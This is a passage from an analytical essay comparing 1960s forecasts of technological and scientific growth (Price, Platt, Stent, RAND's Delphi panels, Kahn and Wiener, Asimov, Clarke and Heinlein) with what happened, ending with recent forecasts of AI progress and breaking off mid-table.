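Toffler's claims about second-order effects were better supported, and the commission's report contains one of the clearest examples. The mechanical cotton picker was meant to harvest cotton more cheaply. At a trial in Mississippi in 1944, a machine picked about fifty times as much in an hour as a field hand. As planters bought the machines, they needed fewer families on their land. Many of the displaced families were black, and they moved to cities just as factories there were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they might have taken. City governments then had to find housing, schools and welfare for them.

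Bowen, the commission's chairman, traced this chain in his introduction. According to the report, the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. It concludes that too many of those who left "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". The machine was only one cause. Better wages in the cities were already drawing people away, which gave planters another reason to mechanise.

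Neither the manufacturer nor the planter had to pay for what happened in Chicago or Detroit. Toffler made the same point about detergents, which companies privately decided to sell and taxpayers then had to pay to remove from the water supply. The commission suggested a system of "social accounts" to weigh such costs against the benefits. Toffler wanted somebody to study major technologies before they spread, to learn how they would affect nature, society, people's values and the pace of further change.

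Toffler supported a proposal by Congressman Emilio Daddario for a federal Technology Assessment Board. Congress adopted a version of it in 1972, when it created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its members. The office wrote some 750 reports before Congress stopped its funding in 1995. The office had no power to forbid a technology, whereas Toffler had wanted an agency that could ask a court to delay an invention.

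An assessment also records in writing what people expected, and without such a record it is hard to say that any effect was unanticipated. A 1937 federal report, prepared under the sociologist William Ogburn, asked whether the mechanical cotton picker would send the South's surplus workers into northern cities. John Rust, one of the machine's inventors, worried so much about the sharecroppers that he looked for ways to limit its use. The government had a warning and did little about it, so the consequences were not unforeseen, though they can look that way.

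An effect counts as unanticipated only if people with good reason to look for it did not write it down beforehand. A fair test would choose whose forecasts to use before anyone knows the result, because among thousands of forecasters, someone will have predicted almost any effect and someone else will have missed it. Showing that effects are usually wider than expected also requires counting the predicted effects that never happened, and the Triple Revolution memorandum is the obvious place to start.

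### Employment since 1966

The memorandum described a crisis that was already under way. The government's household survey gives these yearly averages for the United States:

| Year | People with jobs (millions) | Unemployment rate | Share of people aged 16 and over with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 73 | 3.8% | 57% |
| 1982 | 100 | 9.7% | 58% |
| 2000 | 137 | 4.0% | 64% |
| 2010 | 139 | 9.6% | 59% |
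| 2024 | 161 | 4.0% | 60% |

The number of people with jobs more than doubled, and the share of adults with jobs was slightly higher in 2024 than in 1966. The two peaks in unemployment followed a severe rise in interest rates and a financial crisis. If automation had been responsible, unemployment should have been highest when productivity was growing fastest. But productivity growth fell to about 1.5 per cent a year between 1973 and 1995, when unemployment was often high, and roughly doubled in the late 1990s, when unemployment fell to 4 per cent. A later study from the National Academies Press argued that foreign competition made American jobs and wages depend on adopting new technology quickly.

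These averages do not show that factory employment fell from nearly 18 million to under 13 million while the workforce doubled. The share of men aged 25 to 54 with a job dropped from about 95 per cent to 86, and the overall share did not fall because the share of women of that age with a job rose from under half to three-quarters. The computers of 1964 did not do what the committee expected of them, though more capable machines still might.

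The link between work and income did loosen in one respect. Government payments to individuals grew from about 7 per cent of Americans' personal income in 1966 to about 18 per cent in 2024. Most of that money pays for pensions and medical care, largely for retired people.

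## The case that growth would level off: Price, Platt and Stent

Toffler and the automation commission disagreed about how much the pace of change had risen, but neither expected it to fall. Derek de Solla Price, John Platt and Gunther Stent expected it to fall because recent growth had been so fast. They agreed that this growth was extraordinary, and thought its speed was the best reason to expect it to end soon.

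### Price and the size of science

Price trained as a physicist before he became a historian of science at Yale. According to *The Science of Impact*, as a young man he sorted a run of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* into piles by decade, and the heights of the 28 piles resembled an exponential curve. He went on to count journals, authors and abstracts. In lectures he gave in 1959, later published as a book and quoted in The Portal Wiki's *Science Since Babylon*, he reported that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since the middle of the seventeenth century, a rate that produces roughly a millionfold increase in three hundred years.

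This growth explains Price's best-known statistic, that 80 to 90 per cent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. If the number of people who have ever entered science doubles every fifteen years, and a scientist lives for 45 years after starting work, seven-eighths of them are still alive. Like Boulding's claim about his own lifetime, this had been true at every earlier date, as The New York Review of Books pointed out. In *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, Gastfriend infers from the statistic that the advances of the past two hundred years may be only a small part of what is to come, but Price drew nearly the opposite conclusion.

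In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price argued that science had grown by five orders of magnitude and could not grow by another two. If it did, there would be two scientists for every "man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and they would cost twice as much money as the country had (the passage is reprinted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). Scientific workers already made up about 2 per cent of the American labour force. Fewer than six more doublings would make every worker a scientific worker, and at ten to fifteen years per doubling, that would happen between about 2019 and 2048.

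The argument is sound, and it requires no theory of how science works, because there cannot be more scientists than people. But it gives only the latest possible date for the end of the growth, which could just as well stop when scientists make up 3 per cent of the labour force as when they make up 30.

Price thought money would run out much sooner. He estimated that the number of good scientists rises only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research rises as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would then take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. The United States was spending about 3 per cent of its national product on research and development, so it would have needed to spend 243 per cent. His exponents were rough, but even if the cost had risen only in proportion to the number of scientists, the country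 would have needed to spend 27 per cent.

Price expected some growth curves to swing up and down as they neared their ceilings. He called this "hunting" and found it in the output of minerals. In other cases, conditions would change and a new growth curve would start with the old ceiling as its floor. He called this "escalation" and gave the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages as an example.

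Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, dated the start of the slowdown to about 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. He expected the transition to take about three doubling periods, or 30 to 45 years, however high the ceiling was, so free growth would virtually break down between 1980 and 1995. That seems too short, because three doubling periods on a logistic curve cover only the rise from about a quarter of the ceiling to three-quarters. Going from a tenth to nine-tenths takes more than six.

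He also tried to explain the growth rate. He reasoned that an average paper receives one citation a year and that it takes about twelve citations to make a new paper, so every twelve existing papers should yield one more each year, a growth rate of about 8 per cent. This describes the growth more than it explains it, because if the literature grows by a twelfth each year and every new paper cites twelve older ones, the older ones must average one citation a year.

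### Why early figures cannot show the ceiling

Price needed the argument from absurdity because nobody can tell from a growth curve where a distant ceiling lies. Suppose a researcher measures a quantity every fifteen years and gets 1.00, 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48. The table shows the exponential that best fits these figures, which doubles every 15.5 years, and two logistic curves fitted to them with different ceilings.

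| Year | Measured | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 30 | 3.88 | 3.85 | 3.88 | 3.92 |
| 45 | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.48 | 7.42 |
| 60 | | 14.7 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| 90 | | 56 | 39 | 30 |
| 120 | | 216 | 72 | 43 |
| 150 | | 825 | 91 | 48 |

The exponential and both logistic curves come within one per cent of every measurement, but by year 150 the exponential is nine times as high as one logistic curve and seventeen times as high as the other. Historical counts are rarely accurate to one per cent. If errors of ten per cent are normal, the researcher can't tell the exponential from the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 until the quantity has reached almost a fifth of that ceiling. Even then, the researcher can learn little from the figures about how high the ceiling is.

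Teli and Dutta (2020), in *Revisiting De Solla Price*, collected 214 published models of how the literature of various subjects had grown. About 35 per cent were exponential, 15 per cent were logistic and 31 per cent followed no definite pattern. Teli and Dutta count both the exponential and logistic models as support for Price, because a logistic curve begins as an exponential. But an exponential curve keeps rising, so only the logistic models show the levelling off that Price predicted.

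Researchers who choose between the curves often rely on more than the data. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2018), a blog copy of an older paper, fits both kinds of curve to a series of jumps in complexity since the universe began. It favors the logistic partly on grounds of "common sense" and concludes that the rate of change has already peaked. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, it also follows that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, though a list of milestones is limited evidence for so broad a conclusion.

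### Platt's plateaus

Price wrote about science, but Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, applied the S-curve to almost everything. In *The Step to Man*, an article in *Science*, Platt (1965) argued that the world was in a transition like adolescence. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling, so people who live at that point see the fastest growth there will ever be, and may expect it to get even faster. Platt thought many curves had reached this point together, because advances in power, communication and control support one another. Change might therefore be more rapid in his own time than at any other "in the whole evolution of the human race", past or future.

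Platt compared it to the shock front at the edge of a supersonic wing, a thin region where air pressure jumps. The pressure stays high behind the front, but the buffeting is over. He thought knowledge and biological technology would go on developing indefinitely, but he expected society to settle into forms that could absorb much more technology without another upheaval.

Travel was one of his best examples. People could reach almost any point on the globe in less than a day, and he doubted that a six-hour flight, or a one-hour rocket, would make as great a difference again. Later experience supports him, since few passengers would pay even for Concorde. He reasoned similarly about bombs, whose power had risen a million-fold in about a decade, from 20 tons of explosive to 20 million. The largest were already bigger than any army needed. The Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever in 1961,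 and both superpowers later moved to smaller warheads. In both cases, growth ended well before it reached any physical limit, because further increases had stopped being useful.

Platt also expected population growth to slow, because cheap contraceptives had made the problem far easier to solve than it had looked five years earlier. The growth rate had peaked about two years before his article appeared. He was too optimistic about disease. He wrote that malaria and tuberculosis had been "essentially wiped out", but together they still kill well over a million people a year.

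His forecast for computers was half right. They had improved by a factor of roughly 100,000 in twenty years, and he reported that designers could foresee another factor of 10 or 100 but did not expect another 100,000 in the next twenty. No signal can cross a machine faster than light, and he thought this limit was close. The fastest computer of 1964 did about three million operations a second and the fastest of 1985 nearly two billion, a gain of about 600 times. Engineers later worked around the limit by running thousands of processors in parallel, and by 2022 the fastest machine did more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.

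Platt's larger mistake was to underestimate how much computers would change daily life. He found it hard to see how even a dramatic extension of their powers could change people's attitudes and habits as much as computers already had, at a time when few people had ever touched one. He made the same mistake about communication. He wrote that once sight and sound could go round the world within two seconds, little remained but to extend the networks. Early Bird, the communications satellite that went into orbit four months before his article, could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel across the Atlantic. Transmission time was indeed close to a plateau, but the number of people who could afford to send something had barely begun to rise, and extending the networks proved revolutionary.

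### Stent and the end of progress

Stent, a molecular geneticist at Berkeley, thought progress would end even in the fields Platt had exempted. He made this case in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* (1969). Dickerson, in a review of the same title for Caltech's magazine, calls it two independent books between one set of covers. The opening chapters describe the rise and fall of molecular genetics. At first, the gene was an abstract concept. In the romantic period that followed, some physicists hoped that genes would reveal new laws of nature. A dogmatic period came after James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. No new laws turned up, and within about twenty years molecular geneticists had answered the question that attracted the best people to the field.

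Stent took this as a model for science in general. Geography has a finite subject because there is only one Earth to map, and he thought chemistry and most of biology did too. He thought physics might be open-ended, but that its experiments would become increasingly expensive and its answers less meaningful to people.

Stent argued that the arts would also stop advancing, but for a different reason. Western artists had moved forward by dropping rules, as composers did when they gave up writing in a key. However, listeners use those rules to recognise patterns. When a composer such as John Cage chooses notes by chance, no rules are left to break, so a later composer can't do anything that an audience would hear as an advance.

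The third part of his case concerned motives. According to the Kirkus review of *The Coming of the Golden Age*, Stent traced progress to a will to power, which parents passed on through the work ethic and the satisfaction of conquering a hostile nature. Success makes life comfortable, and children who grow up in comfort have less reason to want power over nature. Progress therefore removes its own cause, and does so sooner the faster it goes. Stent saw the first signs of this in the beatniks and hippies. He expected a long, leisured golden age to follow, without catastrophe.

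This is a real feedback argument, but the evidence for it came mostly from young people in one unusual place and decade. The number of researchers has multiplied since, and competition for research posts does not suggest a loss of ambition. Molecular genetics also turned out to be a bad example. By 1973 biologists had learned to cut and join DNA from different species, which started genetic engineering. Stent could have called this technique rather than discovery, but in 1977 biologists used the new methods to find that animal genes are often split into pieces, which almost nobody had suspected.

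According to Vinge, Stent wrote that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections. This exception follows from his reasoning, which depends on how much humans can understand and what they want once they are comfortable. The same exception applies to Price's limit, which is based on the number of people. It matters less for Platt's plateaus in travel and weapons, since greater intelligence would not necessarily make a bigger bomb more useful.

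### When a new curve can take over

Stine had implied a reply to Price, Platt and Stent when he said that every kind of vehicle levels off and another kind then starts a new and higher S-curve. Price allowed for this with his idea of escalation. Whether a new curve can keep growth going depends on why the old one leveled off.

Particle accelerators are a good test of Platt's argument because they were his main example of a plateau. A series of inventions had raised their energy from 500,000 electron volts in the late 1920s to 30 billion in the 1960s, about tenfold every seven years. He reported that many people doubted accelerators could repeat this rise in the next 35 years, because a machine of a thousand billion electron volts might take a major fraction of the world's spending on physics.

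The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached 6,800 billion electron volts per beam in 2022. That is only about 140 times the energy of the largest machine under construction when Platt wrote, whereas growth at the old rate would have made it about 140 million times. But physicists had also begun to collide two beams head-on, which wastes much less energy than firing one beam at a stationary target. A beam striking stationary protons would need about 10¹⁷ electron volts to match the Geneva machine, two million times the energy of the 1965 machine. By that measure, accelerator energy kept growing tenfold about every nine years.

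Escalation did get physicists past a technical limit, but not past the limit on money. The collider cost billions, its energy has hardly changed since 2015, and a larger one is unlikely to run before the 2040s.

A new technology can't get past Price's ceiling, just as a new vehicle can't exceed the speed of light. A new science has to take its scientists from other sciences or from other work.

The envelope's growth also depends on how often new technologies arrive. If each one raises the ceiling tenfold and a new one arrives every twenty years, the envelope is exponential. If successive technologies take 20, 40 and then 80 years to arrive, the envelope's growth slows, although every step is as large as before. An old S-curve doesn't show when the next will begin. An envelope is a reasonable guide while a better successor already works on a small scale, the obstacle is specific to the old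 device, and somebody will pay for the new one. People can only hope that the pattern will continue beyond the successors they can already see.

Even in computing, which has the best record of new technologies replacing old ones, forecasts differ widely. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits two curves to 123 years of data. One implies that computing will become about ten times cheaper in the seven years to 2030, and the other about a thousand times. The post treats the faster curve as a serious possibility but doesn't identify what would produce such a gain. *Measuring Moore's Law*, by contrast, finds that the fall in prices slowed markedly for memory chips, custom-designed chips and Intel's processors.

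### The growth of science since 1960

Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, call Price's forecast of a "scientific doomsday" strikingly false, since journals now publish about 3.5 million research papers a year in science, technology and medicine. An article by Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, which Digital Scholarship excerpts, also finds that publications have kept growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction.

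This is a little unfair to Price, who predicted saturation only in the leading countries. In the same 1965 paper, he expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual rate, so that no great country would have a majority of it. China published little in 1965 and now publishes more papers than any other country. Platt's expectation of a plateau not far above 3 per cent of national output has also held up well. American spending on research and development fell to just over 2 per cent in the late 1970s and is now about 3.5 per cent. But a constant share of a growing economy pays for more research every year. Neither saturation in the leading countries nor the growth of science elsewhere brought the breakdown Price expected by 1995.

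The growth rate is harder to establish. Bornmann and Mutz (2015), in *Growth rates of modern science*, counted publications from 1980 to 2012 and found growth of about 3 per cent a year, a doubling every 24 years rather than Price's 10 to 15. They also dated the older works that recent papers cite. This gave growth rates of under 1 per cent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, 2 to 3 per cent until the period between the world wars, and 8 to 9 per cent afterwards. These rates suggest that Price's single exponential was really a series of increasingly steep ones. But the method undercounts old papers that nobody cites any more, which makes later growth look too fast.

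The number of scientific papers has recently been growing faster again. In *The strain on scientific publishing*, Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues found about 47 per cent more articles in 2022 than in 2016. That is 6.6 per cent a year, or a doubling in less than eleven years, which is within Price's range. Papers and scientists had multiplied together in Price's data, but this time the number of practising scientists grew little, if at all, so each had more papers to write, review and read. The number of papers can now keep rising after the number of scientists has levelled off.

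Publishing more papers may even slow the spread of new ideas. Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) reports this argument by the sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans, who studied citations in many fields. They found that in years when a field publishes a great many papers, citations go disproportionately to work that is already famous. Readers with limited time rely on the work everyone already knows.

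### More researchers for each advance

In a 2020 study, Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues measured this problem by dividing the growth rate of American productivity by the number of researchers, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. The number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5 per cent a year. Research productivity in chips, crops and medicines mostly fell too, at different speeds.

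Some economists dispute what the decline means. Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity tends to rise by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage, so a falling percentage is normal. But if 23 times as many researchers produce the same yearly increase, each is still contributing far less. Teresa Fort and colleagues raised a more serious objection in 2025. They traced American firms' patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen and the link between patents and a firm's growth had stayed fairly stable, while growth unrelated to patents had declined. Perhaps ideas are no harder to find, and something else is slowing growth. Patents vary too much in value for this to settle the matter, but it does show that slow growth alone does not measure how hard research has become.

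Citation studies have had similar problems. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since 1945, meaning that later work increasingly cited them alongside the earlier work they drew on, rather than citing them alone. Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that much of the decline came from papers whose references were missing from the database. Such papers automatically get the highest disruption score, and they are more common in the older records.

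Bloom's estimates are still the broadest evidence that advances take more effort than they used to, and they imply a different kind of slowdown from the S-curve. If the number of researchers stopped growing, as Price said it must, and each advance made the next one harder by as much as Bloom and his colleagues estimate for the whole economy, productivity growth of 1 per cent a year would fall to half a per cent after about 33 years and to a quarter of a per cent after a century. Technology would keep improving without limit, but each doubling would take much longer than the one before.

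## How far 1960s forecasts were outpaced by events

Even if growth slowed as Price, Platt and Stent expected, Stine could have been right that every forecast is too conservative, because forecasters might have expected it to slow even more. Testing his claim requires dated forecasts, preferably collected before the results were known.

### Early, late or never

Most studies of old forecasts report a hit rate, the share that came true by their dates. This is a poor test of Stine's claim, and a better one is the direction of error, meaning whether the event came before or after its forecast date. If someone lists inventions for the year 2000, an invention counts as a hit whether it arrives in 1970 or 1999, and as a miss if it arrives in 2005 or never. Every miss therefore came late or not at all, which is the opposite of what Stine claimed.

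People remember a biased sample of forecasts. Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, and writers still quote him because Sputnik went up the next year. Successful forecasts are easier to forget. Gavin Leech, who helped score hundreds of old predictions, often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name.

Checking forecasts too soon also biases the results toward inventions that came early. Suppose forecasters in 1958 predict that twenty inventions will arrive at various dates between 1965 and 2000, and half will come early and half late. Anyone who checks in 1961 may find a few that have already arrived early, but can't find a late one because none is due yet. Stine was in much the same position, since most of the space forecasts he knew of had dates well after 1961.

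### The RAND panels of 1964

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the US Air Force, ran one of the most systematic forecasting exercises of the decade. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned six panels about the next fifty years, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 took part, and just over half of those were RAND staff or consultants.

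The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and then see a summary of the group's answers. This keeps a persuasive speaker or a famous colleague from influencing them. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. The science panel first listed 49 inventions that its members considered urgently needed and feasible. Members then estimated the probability that each invention would arrive in successive periods, and the researchers worked out the year by which each member thought it had a 50 per cent chance of arriving. In the last two rounds, members who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and the others could change their minds.

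The spread of answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width, but closer agreement does not show that the forecasts were accurate. The median date for widespread use of drugs that alter personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The researchers had reworded the question during the study but were unsure whether this explained the shift. They had also told the science panel at the start that the pace of innovation was steadily increasing, which may have encouraged early dates.

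The table compares some of the final dates with events.

| Event | Median forecast | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–70 | 1969 |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | 2020s |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
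| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 2000 |
| Commercial ballistic transport | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |
| Brain linked to a computer to extend intelligence (automation panel) | 2010 | 1985–2600 | Not yet |

Two of the eight came almost on time, and none came early. The forecast for hereditary defects is impressive, because doctors in Paris reported the first clear success of gene therapy in 2000, in infants born without a working immune system. But the eight are not a random sample, because Gordon and Helmer printed exact years mainly for items with a possible military use and showed most of the others as bars on charts.

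The experts did allow for delay. Their 90 per cent confidence date was typically about 1.8 times as far ahead as their 50 per cent date. They put the 50 per cent date for fusion power 22 years ahead, so that ratio gives a 90 per cent date of about 2004, which has also passed.

Events outpaced some of the panels' forecasts. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were 6.1 billion. It expected about 8 billion in 2100, but the world reached that number in 2022. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), RAND's own retrospective on the study, puts that second error at about 80 years. Von Foerster's equation was slightly closer for 2000, although its estimate was too high.

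The automation panel also misjudged the order of events. It expected the machine with an IQ above 150 to come before home delivery of newspapers by electronic means, and the report's picture of 2000 does not include electronic newspapers. Newspapers were publishing on the web by the mid-1990s, about thirty years before a machine could do well on an IQ test.

Whether some forecasts were too early or too late depends on how the predicted event is defined. The science panel expected a central store of data with wide access between 1975 and 1983. That was too late if Lockheed's Dialog search service counts, since it opened to paying customers in 1972, but too early if the event is the World Wide Web, which became public in 1991.

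### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. It lists 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright scored the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and asked why the forecasts were so much more accurate in some fields than in others.

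*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good one that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", 4 meant "just wrong", and 5 meant a forecast so odd that the judge wondered what its makers had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

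About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The highest-rated were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The lowest-rated were human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected that share to come true. He cites their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, some of which they would still have backed at odds of five to one. Those odds imply a probability of up to 83 per cent, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the main hundred even more likely. On this reading, they were badly overconfident.

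Every miss was an innovation that had not arrived by the forecast date, so more than half of the forecasts were too early, the opposite of the error Stine described. Some of the hits may have been late too, because Kahn and Wiener expected most of the innovations long before 2000. But the score covers only the innovations they listed, so it doesn't measure how many important inventions they left out.

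The economist John Kay argues that somebody in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. That person would have expected too little only in electronics. Some forecasts failed because few people wanted the product. Automated grocery shops, for example, were technically possible, but shoppers preferred ordinary ones.

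In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) writes that productivity growth, which he considers the best overall measure of technological change, slowed in most developed countries after 1970.

### Three science fiction writers

Stine rated science fiction writers above scientists as forecasters. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research tested the forecasts of three of the most famous, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate predictions.

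Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from one (already generally known) to five (prescient, with no trend behind it). They usually gave undated predictions the author's average time horizon. The table covers predictions at least thirty years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones.

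| Correct predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult (rated 4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Together the three were right 44 per cent of the time, almost the same as Kahn and Wiener. Asimov's 73 per cent excludes another eight technical predictions that scorers found ambiguous, and it would fall to 48 per cent if all eight counted as wrong. Different scoring standards can change the result even more. The programmer Dan Luu gives the futurist Ray Kurzweil an accuracy of 7 per cent, whereas a project that Karnofsky cites found about as many true as false among Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009.

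Arb scored whether forecasts came true, but not whether the wrong ones were too early or too late, so that has to be judged from individual forecasts. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 and huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea by 2010. Asimov expected ground vehicles in 2014 to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky picked these forecasts as examples of failure, and all were too early. Scientific American likewise concludes from Asimov's 1964 forecasts that almost every technology takes longer than science fiction writers imagine, although Asimov failed to predict the internet.

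Some of the correct predictions were modest. Asimov said that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, and Karnofsky finds that many of Clarke's successes amount to predicting that progress would not be too exciting. A writer who followed Stine's advice and made every forecast bolder would have gotten these predictions wrong.

### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke attributed mistaken forecasts to failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply, as Woolley did with rockets. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for important undiscovered ones. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within a few decades,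 astronomers were working this out from starlight.

Both failures Clarke described make a forecaster too cautious. He had no term for expecting too much, which was the more common error in the lists that later researchers scored. Kahn and Wiener did not lack nerve, and neither did the RAND experts, who refused even to rule out the control of gravity. They typically assumed, wrongly, that if something was possible, somebody would soon make it work and pay for it.

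This does not refute Clarke, because he was writing about people who called things impossible. Testing his idea would require a collection of such statements, including the ones that have held up. Clarke chose famous blunders, which show that failures of nerve happen but not how often.

His idea of a failure of imagination is better supported. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* reproduces his list of expected inventions, such as flying machines, submarines, telephones and robots, and contrasts them with X-rays, which nobody had predicted. Galileo could have understood a helicopter but not a nuclear reactor. Gordon and Helmer conceded that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs, and Time's *The Futurists* reports that forecasters of the period generally admitted the same. Such surprises support Stine's claim, but hit rates omit them. Nobody has found a way to count them,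 because that would require a complete list of important developments and a search for anyone who had predicted each one.

### Space, fusion, medicine and computing

Forecasts of space flight made around the time of Sputnik were mostly too slow, but within a few years they erred in the other direction. In 1964 RAND's experts expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. None of this has happened. Gordon and Helmer attributed the panel's close agreement about the next fifteen years to the firm timetable its members expected to follow. But that timetable depended on money, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from a peak of more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent by 1975.

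Fusion forecasts failed mainly because the technical problem was harder than people thought. Gelman (2018), in *Putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, relays the blogger Mark Palko's explanation that engineers had needed only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor small and reliable enough for a submarine, so people in about 1970 had reason to hope fusion would follow the same path. In December 2022 an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction released.

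Palko also names cancer, where the victory over polio had raised hopes, and artificial hearts. In 1964 the US National Institutes of Health set out to implant one in a patient by the end of the decade. Surgeons in Houston did so in April 1969, but the device only kept the patient alive for about 64 hours while he waited for a transplant. A forecast of the first operation was right, but artificial hearts are still not a routine replacement. Medical forecasts did not all err in the same direction. Gene therapy arrived on time, and the contraceptive pill was already on sale in the United States when RAND's panel predicted simple, cheap birth control for 1970.

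Computing was the exception. Albright's judges rated about 80 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in computers and communication correct, but no more than 50 per cent in any other field. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a separate study in which computing forecasts also did better than the rest. Overall, the nine forecast attributes examined in that study had little connection with accuracy.

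The fastest-changing field was also the easiest to forecast, at least for people who wrote lists of predictions. Albright suggested Moore's law as a possible reason. Engineers could see how much better next year's chips would be, so forecasters only had to think of uses for them. Some of the correct predictions probably came true years earlier than forecast, so this does not contradict Kay's view that people underestimated electronics.

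### Artificial intelligence in the 1960s and now

Forecasts for artificial intelligence were too early, even though chips improved. Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 1985, the most successful AI products were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good's dates for an ultraintelligent machine were also too early.

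Recent AI forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared eighteen months of AI progress with different groups' expectations. According to Todd, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took six to eighteen.

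Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. This was more optimistic than most other forecasts, but the actual score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 per cent reliability. AI did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

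The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 at only 7 per cent.

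The Forecasting Research Institute has also scored forecasts from a tournament it held in 2022. Specialists had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and superforecasters had expected this in 2035. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table lists these forecasts beside the older ones.

| Forecast | Made in | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) |
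|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 10 | 40 |
| IQ above 150 (RAND panel) | 1964 | 26 | about 60 |
| Any work a man can do (Simon) | 1965 | 20 | more than 61 |
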